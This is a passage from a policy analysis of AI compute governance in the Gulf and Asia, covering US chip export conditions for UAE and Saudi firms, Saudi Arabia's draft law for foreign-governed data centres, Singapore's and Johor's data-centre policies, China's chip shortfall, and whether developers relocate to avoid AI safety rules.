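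G42 and Core42 lose their status on 6 April 2027 unless they become "U.S. companies" or get a new approval. Morgan Lewis notes that the rule does not define what becoming a U.S. company means. The American firms face no such deadline.

| Subject | Published condition |
|---|---|
| Who may receive chips | In the UAE, every final recipient and end user must be on the list or have a licence |
| Protection of model weights | None in the July rule |
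| Security and reporting | Required of G42 and Humain in November 2025, but the detailed terms are not public |
| Chinese access | Licences needed for companies based in China, wherever they are; the UAE has agreed to cut AI ties with China |
| Behaviour of models | None |

The United States once had a rule that addressed the gap on model weights. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, would have controlled exports of the most advanced closed models' weights and set security standards for the data centres storing them. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it that May and promised a replacement. In July 2026 the official in charge of export controls told Congress that no replacement was coming.

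Individual licences may still protect model weights. Morgan Lewis reports that some UAE companies have built compliance systems to meet American demands on physical security, cybersecurity and preventing the diversion of chips to other buyers. Guards and strict access control protect the weights in a data centre as well as the chips. But a developer's rivals and the public have no way to check these terms.

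The most consistent conditions concern China. Transformer, an AI policy publication, reported early in these negotiations that G42 had promised not to do business with any company on the US export control list. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, reports that Saudi Arabia's access depends on avoiding Chinese AI technology such as Huawei's chips. These conditions are harder to enforce once the chips are running, because a Chinese company can rent computing time over the internet without receiving a chip, and the July rule does not specify whether such a customer counts as an end user.

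It is also unclear what Washington gained by relaxing its controls on the UAE, according to *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026). Under the rule, US officials are to review "favorably" applications involving MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and called for the commerce secretary to testify.

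### Does any condition cover what models do?

Neither the UAE's own AI rules nor the published chip conditions require a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or delay a release. Under the July rule, OpenAI could train its next model in Abu Dhabi without telling the US government anything about it.

The closest existing terms to such a condition are older and narrower. American export law restricts the use of any controlled product for making nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and the July rule leaves that in place. That restriction covers a buyer who wants chips to design a weapon, but not a model that might later help someone else design one. In their 2024 agreement, Microsoft and G42 also promised to develop AI responsibly. This promise does concern models, but nobody outside the companies and the two governments can judge whether it requires anything specific.

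The export terms don't cover model behaviour because officials already know how to count chips, inspect warehouses and check who owns a company, but have no agreed test for loss of control. They could easily add one of the existing tests for help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Commerce officials already decide case by case whether to approve an applicant, so they could ask for test results as part of the file. G42's approval expires in April, which would be a convenient time to start.

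This American rule is also the fastest in the comparison. It took effect on the day the government first made it public, with no consultation, because US law exempts export controls from the usual requirement to consult. For companies that want to build in Abu Dhabi, it was the most important fast top-down rule of 2026.

### The Saudi plan for data centres under foreign law

In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let data centres in Saudi Arabia operate under another country's law. The idea builds on the "data embassy", a place abroad where a government keeps copies of its records under its own jurisdiction. Estonia has had one in Luxembourg for years. Bahrain applied a similar idea to foreign customers' cloud data in 2018.

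The Saudi draft has three versions:

- In a private hub, a foreign government uses the data centre for itself.
- In an extended hub, a company runs the data centre for customers under the law of a foreign state that has an agreement with Saudi Arabia.
- In a virtual hub, a Saudi-based provider hosts customers' data, and the law of a chosen foreign state governs that data.

Suppose a Japanese insurer wants to run an AI system on cheap Saudi power but fears that Saudi officials could demand its customers' records. In a virtual hub governed by Japanese law, the officials would have to go through the Japanese legal system. The insurer would get cheap electricity without being subject to Saudi data rules, including the requirement to store personal data in the kingdom.

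Such a hub would need a specific agreement between the two countries, according to EnterpriseAM, because the 1961 Vienna Convention, which protects ordinary embassies, may not cover data centres. A company would also want to know what happens to its servers if the two governments fall out. The Arab News opinion article *Saudi Arabia is pioneering the data center embassy model* supports such hubs as an answer to the uneven global distribution of AI.

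The effect on AI safety would depend on the guest country's law. Saudi Arabia has no strict rules on powerful models, so such rules could apply at the hub in Riyadh only if the guest country had them. The proposal would also make it harder for Saudi Arabia to set its own safety terms later, since it would have promised to let foreign law govern at least some of its largest data centres.

### Does quick regulation attract compute?

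Gulf governments can quickly provide land, power lines and building permits, which clearly appeals to developers. The claim that quick regulation attracts compute confuses this with speed in making rules. Arab News reports that Groq, an American chip company, began operating in Saudi Arabia 51 days after its contract took effect, but no AI rule made that possible. Gulf states have few binding rules on AI developers, so the most one can say is that developers like places that build quickly and regulate AI lightly.

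Evidence from the United States also suggests that difficulty with construction affects where data centres are built. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey cited by AGSI, opposition to new data centres in people's own communities rose from 49% to 61% within four months. Gizmodo's account of Together AI's move to Saudi Arabia also emphasises the backlash against data centres. Equipment is short too, since imports met 71% of American demand for large power transformers in 2023.

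The Abu Dhabi timetable is further evidence. The UAE started building within months of the May 2025 announcement. American approval for a first batch of chips took 188 days, and general approval for G42 took 421. American approval was the slowest step, and the UAE could not speed it up by decree.

### Singapore's pause and Johor's growth

Singapore's government used its speed to pause construction of new data centres in 2019, because the country has little land and its data centres used about 7% of its electricity. It lifted the pause in 2022 but kept strict limits. In the first round, four applicants were allocated a total of about 80 megawatts, less than a tenth of Stargate UAE's capacity, and had to meet high standards of energy efficiency. A 2024 plan added at least 300 megawatts.

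The demand moved to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait from Singapore, which had about 10 megawatts of data centres in 2021. By 2024 it had well over a gigawatt, counting projects under construction and planned. Land and power are cheaper in Johor, and a signal to central Singapore takes around a millisecond. A non-Chinese company can also ship Nvidia's best chips there without waiting months for a licence, because Washington does not currently enforce its licence requirement for Malaysia.

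Malaysia is a federation with an elected parliament, and it had no AI law during Johor's data centre boom. If quick AI regulation attracted data centres, Singapore should have had the advantage, because it has published three AI governance frameworks since 2019. But the case is a poor test in one respect, because Singapore turned projects away. Its safety frameworks could have been a small attraction outweighed by its shortage of land and power.

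Johor has since become more selective, and its state government has turned down about three in ten data centre applications, largely over water and electricity. This is a small, state-level version of what Singapore did. In July 2025 Malaysia also began to require permits for re-exporting American AI chips, after US officials worried that buyers were sending them on to China. Both measures again concern resources and trade.

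### China has the power but lacks the chips

China has plenty of electricity but lacks a supply of the best chips, which US export controls have kept out since 2022. This is almost the reverse of the American problem. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, and since 2022 a national programme has steered data centres to western regions with cheap energy. Local governments compete to host AI companies by offering offices, computing time and quick access to officials.

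People in the Chinese industry told Graylin that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leaders, and one rated them below Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. To compensate, Huawei links as many as 8,192 weaker chips into a single system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. This helps with training but does less to lower the cost of running a model for users. Projections in the US Congress suggest that China will match Nvidia's H200, the H100's successor, in 2028.

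According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese developers still rely mostly on recent Nvidia hardware for the largest training runs, which they use through partners abroad. This creates a gap in oversight, because China's filing duty covers only public services and does not apply to a training run in Southeast Asia. The American licence rule covers Chinese companies that buy chips abroad, but it is much harder to apply when they rent them. The host country may have no rule on training.

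Supporters of the controls see the two-generation gap as proof that they work. Critics answer that the foreign training, the bigger clusters and the more efficient methods are what the controls were supposed to prevent. Graylin thinks the controls do burden Chinese developers, but that tightening them further will achieve less and less.

### Could host states gain leverage?

A country holding a large share of the world's AI chips could use them as a bargaining tool by cutting the power, demanding access to a model or threatening to seize the hardware. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, points out that US regulators have no jurisdiction over data centres abroad and so have fewer tools to protect them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, favours data centre partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia, but with safeguards to stop the two countries overtaking the US in compute.

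The worry has some basis in Saudi thinking. Marks's *The Landlord Question* describes growing interest in a national compute exchange that would let the kingdom shape long-term computing costs, as OPEC does for crude oil. But OPEC's members pump more than a third of the world's oil, and the Gulf has a far smaller share of the world's compute. OpenAI has announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts with Nvidia and another 10 with the chip designer Broadcom. All of Stargate UAE would equal a twentieth of that total.

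For now, the United States has more leverage over the Gulf states than they have over it. G42 needs a new US approval by April, and Humain needs one for almost everything beyond its first 35,000 chips. Chips also age quickly, so a host that seized a data centre would have valuable hardware for a few years before falling behind. No Gulf government is known to have threatened to withhold compute in a dispute.

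American policy could still weaken this position. In Congress, supporters of tighter chip controls want to add several bills to the annual defence law, and Trump's tax threat discourages American companies from building in the Gulf. Essaid (2026) suggests in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* that such uncertainty could give the region's own technology companies an edge. Washington would have less influence over a campus owned and used by G42 alone than over one full of American tenants.

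So far, a host country's enemy has done more harm to data centres than any host government has. Iranian strikes took Amazon's services in the UAE and Bahrain offline without either government's consent, and a developer that kept its only copy of a critical system there would have lost access to it for months.

### Do developers move to escape stricter rules?

Companies move data centres to get around rules on electricity, land and chips. Singapore's pause on new data centres sent projects to Johor, local opposition in the US is sending some to Saudi Arabia, and Chinese developers train abroad because US controls keep the best chips out of China. There is no case of a developer moving its computing to avoid an AI safety rule.

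Training a model abroad would do little to free a developer from safety rules. California's law on frontier developers applies to the company, so OpenAI would presumably still have to publish its risk plan if it trained a model in Abu Dhabi. The EU's duties apply to models that a company offers in Europe, wherever it trained them, and China's filing duty also depends on where the users are. A developer can escape these rules only by giving up the customers or moving the company itself, which is much harder than renting servers elsewhere.

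The rules also add little cost. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is a thirty-thousandth of the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE and too small to decide where a company builds a cluster.

A stricter rule could change this. If a government had to approve very large training runs in advance, or capped their size, a developer could save months by training in a country without the rule. A Gulf state with cheap power, approved chips and no law on training would then be an obvious choice. The United States could prevent this by making the same rule a condition of its chip approvals, but only before the chips were shipped.
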